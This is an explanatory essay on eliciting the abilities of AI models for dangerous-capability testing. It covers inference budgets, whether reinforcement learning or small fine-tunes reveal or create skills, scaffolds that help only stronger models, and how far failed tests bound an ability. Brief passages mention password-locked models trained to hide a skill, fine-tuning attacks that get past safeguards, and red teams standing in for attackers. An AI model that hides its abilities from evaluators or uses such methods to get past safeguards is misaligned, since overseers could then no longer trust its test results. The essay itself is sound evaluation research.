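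A larger computing budget can make up for part of the difference between a small training run and a large one. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that matching a model with ten times the training compute takes about 25 times the inference compute. MIRI also found that performance eventually levelled off as the budget grew in every release period it examined, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any given budget.

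### Is it realistic to tell a model that its answer is wrong?

Feedback made the most difference on HLE. Allowing more than one answer raised the success rate by 25 points when models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded.

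McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic when something outside the model can check the answer, such as a program that runs or a formal proof. A hacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked, but a person with an expert question from HLE normally can't tell which answer is right, so the results without feedback are the better guide for that person. Without feedback, the gain on HLE from a larger budget is 8.3 points, compared with 15.5 with it.

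Even those results are generous, because an attempt counts as solved if the model gave the right answer at any point, including when it later switched to a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct answer once they found it. A small pilot suggested that on some benchmarks another language model could recover much of the loss by choosing the best answer.

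Hacking tests are more realistic in the feedback they give a model than in how freely they let it retry. AISI's early cyber ranges had no active defenders, so a failed attack only used up tokens. On a well-defended network, repeated failures might alert someone. A high score after dozens of failed attacks is good evidence of technical skill, but weaker evidence that the model could break into a monitored network.

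### The cost of a larger budget

In AISI's joint study with Irregular, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Ten attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $7,100, which a leading developer can easily afford. But if scores rise by the same amount each time the budget doubles, the cost grows exponentially with the score. A budget 25 times larger could raise the total to nearly $180,000, and testers would have to pay that again for every new checkpoint or scaffold. Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild an existing program in Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

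Testers can save money by recording one expensive attempt and working out afterwards whether the model would have succeeded with smaller budgets. They can't use a low-budget attempt to work out whether the model would have succeeded with more. In *Beyond Success Rate*, DeepSeek v4 Pro seemed to gain almost nothing from a larger budget on Cybench, but its original run had a low budget, so the records contained little evidence about the effect of a larger one.

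A large-budget run can also give misleading results for smaller budgets. METR (2026) points out that agents, like people, may work differently when told their budget. An agent told it has 10 million tokens might use the first million to explore, whereas one told it has only a million might go straight for an answer. The first agent's score at a million tokens would then underestimate what the model can do on a small budget. METR says the size of this effect is unclear.

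## Does further training reveal an ability or create one?

Suppose the developer of M, the model that scored 10% on the hacking benchmark, releases its parameters, and a stranger fine-tunes it on a thousand examples and gets 35%. If the fine-tuning only made M use skills it already had, the testers missed those skills, as they would have with a poor scaffold. If it taught M the skills, 10% was a fair measure of M, and the new ability came from extra training, as it does in a larger run. Counting the stranger's fine-tuning as part of E doesn't settle whether it revealed the skills or created them, because that convention only records who did the training.

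The same doubt applies to developers' own post-training, including the 26-point gain METR measured for GPT-4. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* treats nearly all such gains as drawing out what pre-training put there. It compares developers to Formula 1 teams, which start a season with a new chassis and engine and then gain more from aerodynamic changes than from a new chassis. It also says that post-training can teach new skills, but that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

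### Success within k attempts

The usual check is to let the model try many times before the extra training. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

- Chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100).

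| Chance per attempt | Success within 100 attempts | Success within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

A test with one attempt per task would probably record all three models as unable to do it. If fine-tuning then raised the first model's success rate to 60%, the ability would look new, although a user could already have got the same result by trying repeatedly.

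Repeated failure does not prove that a model lacks an ability. Even a model that fails 128 times in a row could have a success rate of up to about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). Correct answers can also be lucky guesses. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts.

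### Evidence that reinforcement learning sharpens what is there

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, using pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

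Further training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. For example, a model might solve one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%, for an average of 15.5%. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second. If training changes the rates to 80% and zero, the average rises to 40%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem, however many attempts it gets.

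GRPO, a common training algorithm, can easily cause this kind of loss. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and GRPO makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. If the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, a group of 16 contains a success only about 15% of the time.

To check whether the starting model was just guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems. They also saw the same pattern in programming problems, where a program must pass a set of tests and is very hard to guess. They further claim that the trained models' reasoning already lies within what the starting model would write, but this claim rests partly on a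 probability analysis of only two problems.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 20 released models on physics and mathematics and split their gains into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting problems lost in the same way, the third part never added more than 2.1 points. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, most of the change came from finishing within the limit. On one group of problems, the trained models scored 68%, while the starting models scored 44% with 4,000 tokens and 80% with 64,000. A tester using a tight token limit could therefore easily mistake a habit of writing shorter answers for a new ability.

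Further training can improve scores substantially even when it adds no new method. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles in two ways, working forwards from the start or backwards from the result. At first it chose between them at random and scored about 80%. Reinforcement learning on harder puzzles trained it to choose the method that suited each puzzle, which raised its score above 95%. Models trained on only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%, and none developed the other.

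### Evidence that it can build something new

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught models separate operations on strings of text, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to combine the operations. The models could then handle combinations they had never seen, including longer ones. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a more dramatic change. They invented a programming language for puzzles based on an old Flash game, so it could not have appeared in any model's pre-training data. An open-weight model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed too, because there were no successes to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, before switching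 to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose sharply, and the final model solved all the test puzzles.

At the researchers' default settings, those 450 steps involved about 346,000 attempts. The experiment can't rule out that the original model had some chance of success, but that chance was too small to be useful to anyone using the model. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, however, trained models still did badly when a task in a different set of problems called for an unconventional solution. In *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematics problems, accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

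*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) also controlled the pre-training data. The researchers trained a model to rewrite strings of symbols one step at a time, then set problems whose step-by-step solutions exceeded the token limit, so the model had to merge steps. Before reinforcement learning, it failed in all 1,024 attempts on the two hardest levels. Afterward, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter language model and logic circuits, the trained model used a type of shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required.

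The shortcuts were new, but the language model may already have had the underlying ability. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions fit within the token limit, so a higher limit might have been enough for it to solve some of the harder ones.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the two camps. The researchers pre-trained small models on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning improved only single-attempt scores, as Yue and colleagues would expect. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, raised scores at 128 attempts by up to 42 points. The models still needed some exposure to a subject in pre-training, because reinforcement learning could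 carry their skills into a new subject that made up 1% of the pre-training data but not into one that made up 0.1% or less.

This is the most convincing account so far because it explains both camps' results. Standard mathematics and programming benchmarks cover material that models have already been trained on heavily.

The evidence on agents is thinner. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) answer yes in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, based on questions where the agent must do one search to find out what to search for next. With 64 attempts at each question, the trained agent solved 81 of 100, compared with 77 before training. It gained five questions and lost one, which could easily be chance. All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and leading developers may train for much longer and on more varied tasks.

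### What a thousand examples can do

Small fine-tunes are the more pressing case for safety testers because almost anyone can afford one. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on 30 AIME problems rose from 26.7% to 50%, and to 56.7% when they extended its reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. They suggest that the model had already gained the ability to reason during pre-training, and that their fine-tune "just activates it".

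By the researchers' own grading, only 53.6% of the 1,000 worked answers were correct. This supports their view, because it suggests the model was probably learning a way of working more than mathematical facts. *LIMO* (2025) makes a similar claim about training on a few hundred examples. The idea goes back to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that models acquire nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pre-training and later learn only which style to use.

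Critics have questioned how much the small dataset achieved. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) found that carefully selecting examples added little, while adding more examples helped, though with diminishing returns on hard problems. Given several attempts, models fine-tuned on small datasets could potentially solve as many AIME problems as DeepSeek-R1, a leading reasoning model of the time, but they were much less reliable. Muennighoff and colleagues' own comparison also shows the limits of 1,000 examples, since a model of the same size trained on 800,000 scored 72.6%. *It's Not That Simple* (2025) disputes a different claim, that *s1* had found a way to turn extra thinking time into better answers. Most of that effect came from cutting the model's reasoning short at the lower settings, and it also appeared in models without the fine-tuning.

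"Activates" also may not be the right word. Learning from a stronger model's written reasoning is called distillation, and Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model solved more problems than its starting model even when both had many attempts. They therefore count distillation as adding new reasoning patterns. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a majority vote over 64 of the original model's answers did worse than their fine-tuned model. But a majority vote discards right answers that are rare, so this result doesn't show whether the original model already had the ability.

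### Four criteria and their hard cases

The number of training examples means little unless we know what the starting model could already do. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Qu gave the same 100 examples of combined operations to two versions of a small model. The version that already knew both operations reached 45% after reinforcement learning, while the version that knew only one stayed at zero. Sun and colleagues used 742 training puzzles, fewer than the 1,000 examples in *s1*, but their result is the better example of a new ability.

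The share of original training compute used in further training also doesn't show whether an ability was already there. The *s1* fine-tune took about seven chip-hours, roughly a millionth of a four-week run on 10,000 chips, which seems too little to have taught the model much. But many of the released models in Yang's study had far longer extra training and solved hardly any new problems. The compute needed to obtain an ability does matter for deciding who could obtain it.

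A better test is whether the original model sometimes succeeds, because this measures the ability directly. The test is hard to apply to a version of Google's Gemma in Qu's experiment, which could do both operations but had not been trained on them combined. It failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems, yet reinforcement learning raised its success rate to 48%. When Qu checked the training problems, the original model had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each. Two other models with the same preparation learned nothing. The few successes in 128,000 attempts may explain why this model improved and the others didn't, and no ordinary test would have found them.

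The last criterion is whether the new data contains knowledge the model lacked. This works well for facts. If a model doesn't know a password and the fine-tuning data includes it, fine-tuning has given the model the ability to log in. The criterion works badly for reinforcement learning, where the data may contain only problems and a scoring rule, and the model has to find the method. It is also hard for outsiders to apply, because they usually can't see the pre-training data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates that adapting a model to a task often takes only kilobytes of information, but even that little can add a new ability, since a password takes up less than a kilobyte.

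### A working rule

The clearest cases are models that researchers have deliberately trained to hide a skill, because they know it was there before a fine-tune brings it back. For other models, a reasonable rule combines repeated attempts with a look at the training data:

1. Give the original model good prompts, suitable tools and a generous token limit, and let it try each task 1,000 times. If it succeeds more often than guessing would explain, later training revealed the ability.
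2. If it never succeeds, test the parts of the task separately. If it can't do one of them and the training supplied that part, the training created the ability.
3. If it can do every part but never the whole, count the ability as created, and record what it cost to create.

By this rule, most of the gains studied by Yang and by Yue and colleagues came from abilities the models already had, but further training probably created the puzzle-solving ability in *RL Grokking Recipe*. The *s1* result can't be classified until someone counts how often the original model succeeds over many attempts.

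The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary. A tester who can afford only 100 attempts will miss more rare successes and so classify more abilities as new. At AISI's average of $10 for a long hacking attempt, 1,000 attempts would cost $10,000 per task. Testers can make far fewer attempts at tasks that need a laboratory or an expert marker. Dividing a task into parts is also a matter of judgement. Qu found models that failed at an operation on its own but used it correctly inside a longer solution.

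The third step could reasonably count the ability as revealed instead of created, since a model that has all the parts is closer to the ability than one that lacks them. Counting it as created fits what testers can observe, because no amount of prompting or retrying would have shown them the finished skill unless they trained the model themselves. If a stranger can get the same result from an open-weight model with seven chip-hours of training, testers should do that training whichever label applies.

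## Why do some methods help only larger or newer models?

A fine-tune or scaffold that adds 25 points to one model's score can add nothing to another's, or lower it. When that happens, scale and elicitation are not separate sources of unexpected abilities, because whether the method works depends on the larger training run.

### The interaction between model and method

In a new version of the hacking example, the developer tries a scaffold that makes the model write a full plan before it runs any commands. M writes bad plans and then follows them, while its larger successor, M′, writes good ones.

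| | Plain scaffold | Planning scaffold | Gain from planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 10% | 7% | −3 points |
| M′ | 12% | 35% | +23 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two gains:

- Interaction = [C(M′, planning) − C(M′, plain)] − [C(M, planning) − C(M, plain)] = 23 − (−3) = 26 points

Three of the four scores are far below the 30% threshold. A tester who had only those three and assumed that the effects of model and scaffold add up would predict 10 + 2 − 3 = 9% for M′ with planning, but the actual score is 35%.

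Some interactions depend on how the score is expressed. In the first worked case, better tools raised M's success rate from 10% to 35% and that of M′ from 35% to 70%, so the larger model gained 10 points more. But the tools multiplied M's odds of success by 4.8 and those of M′ by only 4.3, so the larger model gained slightly less when measured in odds. If a method hurts one model and helps another, however, no change of scale can remove the difference.

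*Live-SWE-agent* (2025) tested a scaffold that helped a larger model but hurt a smaller one. The scaffold encourages a model to write its own tools, such as a script for searching code, while it fixes a software bug. On 50 problems, this raised GPT-5's score from 60% to 68% but cut that of the much smaller GPT-5-Nano from 44% to 14%, a 38-point difference in the scaffold's effect. GPT-5-Nano did not understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

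GPT-5-Nano solved 15 fewer of the 50 problems, too large a drop to attribute to chance, while GPT-5 solved only four more. *Live-SWE-agent* also concludes that the benefit keeps growing as models get stronger, but its larger test doesn't support this. On all 500 problems, GPT-5-Mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gained between 3 and 5 points, and the gains didn't clearly rise with model strength. The results are more consistent with a minimum level of ability needed to benefit than with a benefit that rises steadily.

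### Methods with a threshold

Four of the methods in the survey of emergent abilities by Wei and colleagues did nothing or did harm below a certain size of model and helped above it:

| Method | What it involves | Smallest model it helped | Training compute, in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad, for adding 8-digit numbers | Fine-tuning a model to write down intermediate results | LaMDA, 40 million parameters | 9 × 10^19 |
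| Chain-of-thought prompting, for mathematics word problems | Showing worked solutions in the prompt | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Instruction tuning | Fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions | FLAN, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Self-assessed correctness | Having a model estimate the chance that its own answer is right | An Anthropic model, 52 billion | 2.6 × 10^23 |

The highest of these thresholds is about 3,000 times the lowest, so there is no general size at which methods start to work.

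Instruction tuning did the most visible harm to small models. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models of five sizes on about 40 tasks phrased as instructions, then tested them on other kinds of task. Scores fell for the three models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and rose substantially for those with 68 and 137 billion. They tested no model between 8 and 68 billion parameters, so the threshold could be anywhere within a nearly twentyfold range of training compute. Instruction tuning is now a standard part of post-training, but a developer who had stopped at 8 billion parameters would have seen it make all three models worse at unfamiliar tasks.

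### Why a weak model can't use a good method

Chain-of-thought prompting makes a model depend on its own intermediate steps. Suppose a problem takes five steps, all of which must be right. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time will solve 3% of such problems by writing out the steps, and one that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve 59%. If both models can solve 10% without writing out the steps, the method hurts the first model and helps the second. It starts to help when accuracy per step passes 63%, since 0.63^5 is about 10%.

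Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that, when prompted to reason step by step, small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than when they answered directly. Large models gained most on hard problems. The scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models more than doubled on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but on one-step problems scores fell or changed very little.

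They also tested two other explanations. To see whether the benefit came only from extra computation, they had the model write a row of dots in place of the steps. To see whether the steps merely helped the model recall what it knows, they had it write them after the answer. Neither variation did much better than answering directly, so the content of the steps matters, and a model that writes wrong ones can't benefit. The researchers also compared PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version with the 540-billion one and found that the larger model avoided many of the smaller one's missing steps and misunderstandings.

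Wei, Bosma and colleagues suggest that learning 40 tasks during instruction tuning may use up a small model's whole capacity, while a larger model may have room left to learn the general skill of following instructions.

Some scaffolds require even more of the model, because it has to build part of the method itself. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) started with a program that uses a language model to improve code, then had the program improve its own code. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs produced a gain of 3% or more. Some of the changes GPT-3.5 proposed, such as replacing text at random in a small share of lines, did little harm to short solutions but damaged the improvement program. The researchers did not see this failure with GPT-4.

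### Thresholds that moved

Within months, another group got instruction tuning to work on a much smaller model. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) used T5, a Google model trained to fill in missing pieces of text, with one part that reads the input and another that writes the output. Wei and colleagues note that the 11-billion-parameter version learned to follow instructions for unfamiliar tasks, although FLAN had needed 68 billion parameters. By their figures, T5 also took only about a quarter as much training compute, and they add that models with this two-part design usually do better after fine-tuning. Because 11 billion parameters is not much more than 8 billion, the result makes it less likely that capacity alone explains the harm at the smaller size.

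OpenAI's InstructGPT lowered the model size needed by combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to much larger models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version beat random guessing, while LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Better training data may have helped PaLM, since it included more computer code and more languages, but PaLM's design also differed, and nobody has tested each change separately.

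Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to which methods are worth trying. A new small model can reach the threshold for a method to work even if last year's large model did not, and if the new model is open-weight, anyone can apply the method to it.

### Using fine-tuning to forecast the next model

Fine-tuning can also allow weaker models to begin succeeding at a task, which offers a way to forecast the abilities of stronger models. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tested checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. With a few-shot prompt, accuracy began to climb only once loss had fallen to a certain level, as in the experiments by Du and colleagues. After fine-tuning on the task, accuracy began to climb at a higher loss, meaning in a weaker model. With more fine-tuning examples, it began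 to climb in even weaker models.

They described the pattern with two formulas:

- Score = B + A × max(L* − L, 0)
- L*(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

L is the model's pre-training loss, L* is the loss at which its score begins to rise, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. B is the score before the rise and A is the slope after it. The forecast takes three steps:

1. Fine-tune checkpoints that still fail with a few-shot prompt, using different amounts of data, down to a few hundred examples.
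2. Fit A, B, k, α and C to all the resulting scores together.
3. Set D to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt, and calculate L*. This is the loss at which a future model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

The researchers fitted the formulas only to 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, then used the two larger models to find where few-shot scores actually began to rise. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true value. They then left out the stronger of these checkpoints to see how early they could have forecast this successfully. The figures below compare the training compute of the best model used in the forecast with that of the first model to succeed.

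| Benchmark | How far ahead the forecast worked |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

This is progress on forecasting an ability that no current model shows, which was not possible with the curve-fitting methods of Krajewski and colleagues. But if a developer's next model takes ten times as much compute, it would be outside the range of all four forecasts. On GSM8K, a later forecast with more data failed narrowly, so the figure of 3.9 is somewhat high.

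An error of 0.1 nats can also be large in practice. Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. The researchers forecast that success would begin about 0.15 nats beyond that model, which they converted to roughly 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. LLaMA 2 has no version that large, so the forecast remains untested.

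The first formula also implies that the gain from fine-tuning depends on the model's loss. Fine-tuning adds almost nothing until the loss falls below the point at which the fine-tuned model begins to improve. The gain then grows as models improve, and levels off once a few-shot prompt begins to work too. A fine-tune that failed on one model could therefore be valuable on a slightly stronger one. If fine-tuning brings out an ability in today's model, safety testers can take that as a warning that users of the next model may need only a prompt.

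Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability or speeds up the development of a new one, but the forecast doesn't depend on the answer. The forecast requires training examples for the task. Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning to help less with agents, which may have to combine many skills.

Researchers can also forecast how much a method will improve a model's scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined the standard benchmark scores of 77 open models into three measures of general ability. They fitted S-shaped curves for GSM8K scores with and without chain-of-thought prompting, using only the 47 models trained with no more compute than LLaMA 2's 7-billion-parameter version. The curves accurately predicted the scores of the 30 larger models. The gain from chain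 of thought rose much more steeply with ability than the extra gain from taking a majority vote over five answers.

The benefit of chain of thought seemed to start at a threshold across five sizes of LaMDA, but it looks like a smooth curve across dozens of models. A developer could use such a curve to estimate how much a known method will help its next model. Drawing the curve requires testing the method on many models, so a developer can't do this for a scaffold that nobody has invented yet.

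### Methods that help weaker models more

In other experiments the weaker model gained more. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had AI models write scaffolds to help two others answer questions about what people in a story know, believe or want. With the same five models writing the scaffolds, GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 49% to 75%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 76% to 87%. Scaffolds never lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average score on any benchmark, but they lowered Gemini's in 9 of 20 cases, mostly where it was already doing well.

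Models gained more when they had more room to improve (a correlation of 0.75). On BigToM, one of the four benchmarks, both models started at about 50% and gained almost the same amount, 39 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 42 for Gemini. The weaker model's larger gains therefore came mostly from its lower starting scores.

Many of the scaffolds also answered many of the questions with ordinary code instead of the model. In the runs the researchers could trace, code answered about 94% of the BigToM questions. One scaffold written by Claude Opus 4.7 used code for nearly every question on all four benchmarks and scored 88%. A scaffold like that would give any two models the same score, so the weaker model would gain more. That gain would be little evidence of what either model can do, although the scaffold would be just as useful to someone who only wanted the answers.

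Scores depended heavily on which model wrote the scaffold. GPT-5.4-mini gained 17 to 22 points from scaffolds it wrote for itself and an average of 27 to 31 points from scaffolds other models wrote. When Opus 4.7 reasoned for longer while writing the scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 71% to 86%. A new model can therefore raise an old model's score. In the hacking example, M′ might write the scaffold that takes M past the threshold, so a larger training run would cause an elicitation surprise in a model the developer had already released.

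The evidence is less certain for teams of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Adding agents tended to lower the score where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, which suggests that teams mainly help weaker models. However, *PACE* (2026) points out that high and low starting scores in such studies come from different benchmarks, so the kind of task could explain the pattern. The effect of a team did vary by task, from an 81% relative improvement in financial analysis to a 70% decline in a planning game.

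*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the claim on customer-service tasks and found that a single agent did better than a team of agents at every level of ability when the simulated user stayed the same. But the team was poorly built. Its planner couldn't see the tool descriptions, and the agent in charge of the database made only 25% of the record changes as instructed.

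Starace's results on GAIA, the benchmark for research assistants, help reconcile these findings because they cover three Claude models of different strength on easier and harder questions. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffolds, excluding attempts that the technical fault spoiled.

| Model, from weakest to strongest | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
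| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

Opus did well on the easier questions with any scaffold, so it had little left to gain. It had more room to improve on the harder questions and could use the extra structure. Haiku's gap on the easier questions was large because one scaffold hurt its performance. Having to write a full plan first cut its score to 23%, about half its score with its best scaffold.

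A method helps when the model still fails often enough to benefit and can do what the method requires. Methods that provide the skill a task needs, such as a calculator or a program that solves the task, require little of the model and tend to help weak models more. Strong models tend to gain more from planning, long reasoning and writing tools, which require much more skill. On some benchmarks, they also tend to gain more from larger token budgets. Tests for dangerous abilities usually involve hard tasks that current models mostly fail, so a stronger model has plenty of room to gain.

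### Trying failed methods again

Testers have to retry methods that failed on the last model when they test the next one, so they should keep each rejected method with a note of why it failed. If M wrote incoherent plans or got stuck in loops, a stronger model may do better, and the method should be among the first they try on M′. If a verifier added nothing because M already solved nearly every task, there is less reason to retry it until the tasks get harder.

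A first check could try ten rejected methods once each on AISI's 71 hacking tasks, which would take no more attempts than trying a single method ten times per task. One attempt per task is enough to notice a jump from 12% to 35%, which is more than three times the difference chance would typically produce. It would not reliably detect a 5-point gain, so a model that scores just below a threshold needs more attempts with each method.

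## Can testing show that a model lacks an ability?

If a model M breaks into a test server, and the testers can rule out luck and leaked answers, they have shown that M can break into that server. If M fails, they have shown only that it failed with one setup E, meaning one combination of prompt, scaffold, token budget and number of attempts. A better setup might raise the score C(M, E), so the score is a lower bound on what M can do.

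*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it performs well with the prompt the tester uses. It possesses the ability if it would perform well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary isn't. Nobody can try every reasonable prompt, so it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges this and treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

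### What a run of failures proves

Repeated failures do limit how often M can succeed in the setup that produced them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The value of p at which that chance is 5% gives the testers an upper bound:

- Upper bound on p, at 95% confidence = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 failures, the testers can say with 95% confidence that M succeeds less than 1% of the time, and after 3,000 failures, less than 0.1%.

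If someone later builds a scaffold with which M succeeds 40% of the time, the 1% figure is still correct for M with the old scaffold. Another 2,700 attempts with the old scaffold would have tightened that bound but would not have shown that M could succeed more often with a new one.

Testers can also overstate n by counting repeated attempts at the same task as independent trials. If M makes ten attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks and always fails, it has failed 710 times. But if M can reliably do some kinds of task and never others, ten attempts at one task are hardly more informative than one, so the number of independent trials is closer to 71. M might then be able to do about 4% of similar tasks, whereas 710 independent failures would give a bound of 0.4%.

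Even a tight bound applies only to the test tasks. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a failed test is good evidence of safety only if the testers have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, and if a model that fails the test tasks is also unable to do the dangerous ones. If a model can't exploit a software flaw but could get into the same network by tricking an employee, failing a test on software flaws is weak evidence that the network is safe. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate.

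### Matching the attacker

A developer doesn't need to know everything a model could ever do in order to judge the risk of misuse. It needs to know what the people with access to the model could get it to do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls the method for finding this out "human-bounding elicitation". The argument runs as follows:

1. The developer works out who might misuse the model, and what skills, money, time and access they would have.
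2. A red team with at least as much of each tries to get the dangerous result.
3. If the red team fails, the attackers it stands in for would probably fail too.

Redwood's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all the likely attackers combined, and its members are probably more skilled. OpenAI's framework similarly calls for tests that approximate the high end of what attackers could draw out, including fine-tuning if the company plans to release the parameters. The European Union's code of practice for AI also requires companies that sign it to match the capabilities of potential misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

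A test that fails to bring out an ability is most reassuring when the testers have better access to the model than attackers do. Barnett and Thiergart suggest letting testers fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) offers some support for this approach. It found that changing a model's parameters or internal activity can help predict how well the model resists new prompt-only attacks, and that fine-tuning on a few examples can give a conservative estimate of that resistance. Those experiments were about getting past safeguards, though, which is easier than bringing out a skill that a model barely has.

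Comparing the red team's resources with an attacker's is harder than the example of lone terrorists suggests. A red team of 100 people working for four weeks puts in 400 person-weeks. If 5,000 outside programmers each spend a week on M over the following year, they put in more than twelve times as much work. Most of them mean no harm, but if one of them publishes a better scaffold, an attacker with little skill can copy it. Redwood answers that the red team can read the same publications, but this works only if the team tests M again.

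Redwood therefore limits the argument to "stationary" deployments, in which the model and the ways people use it stay fixed. When methods are improving, it recommends repeating the tests at intervals, which treats a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones. In the first hacking example, a red team could have matched M's attackers perfectly on the day of release and still missed the 35% score a year later.

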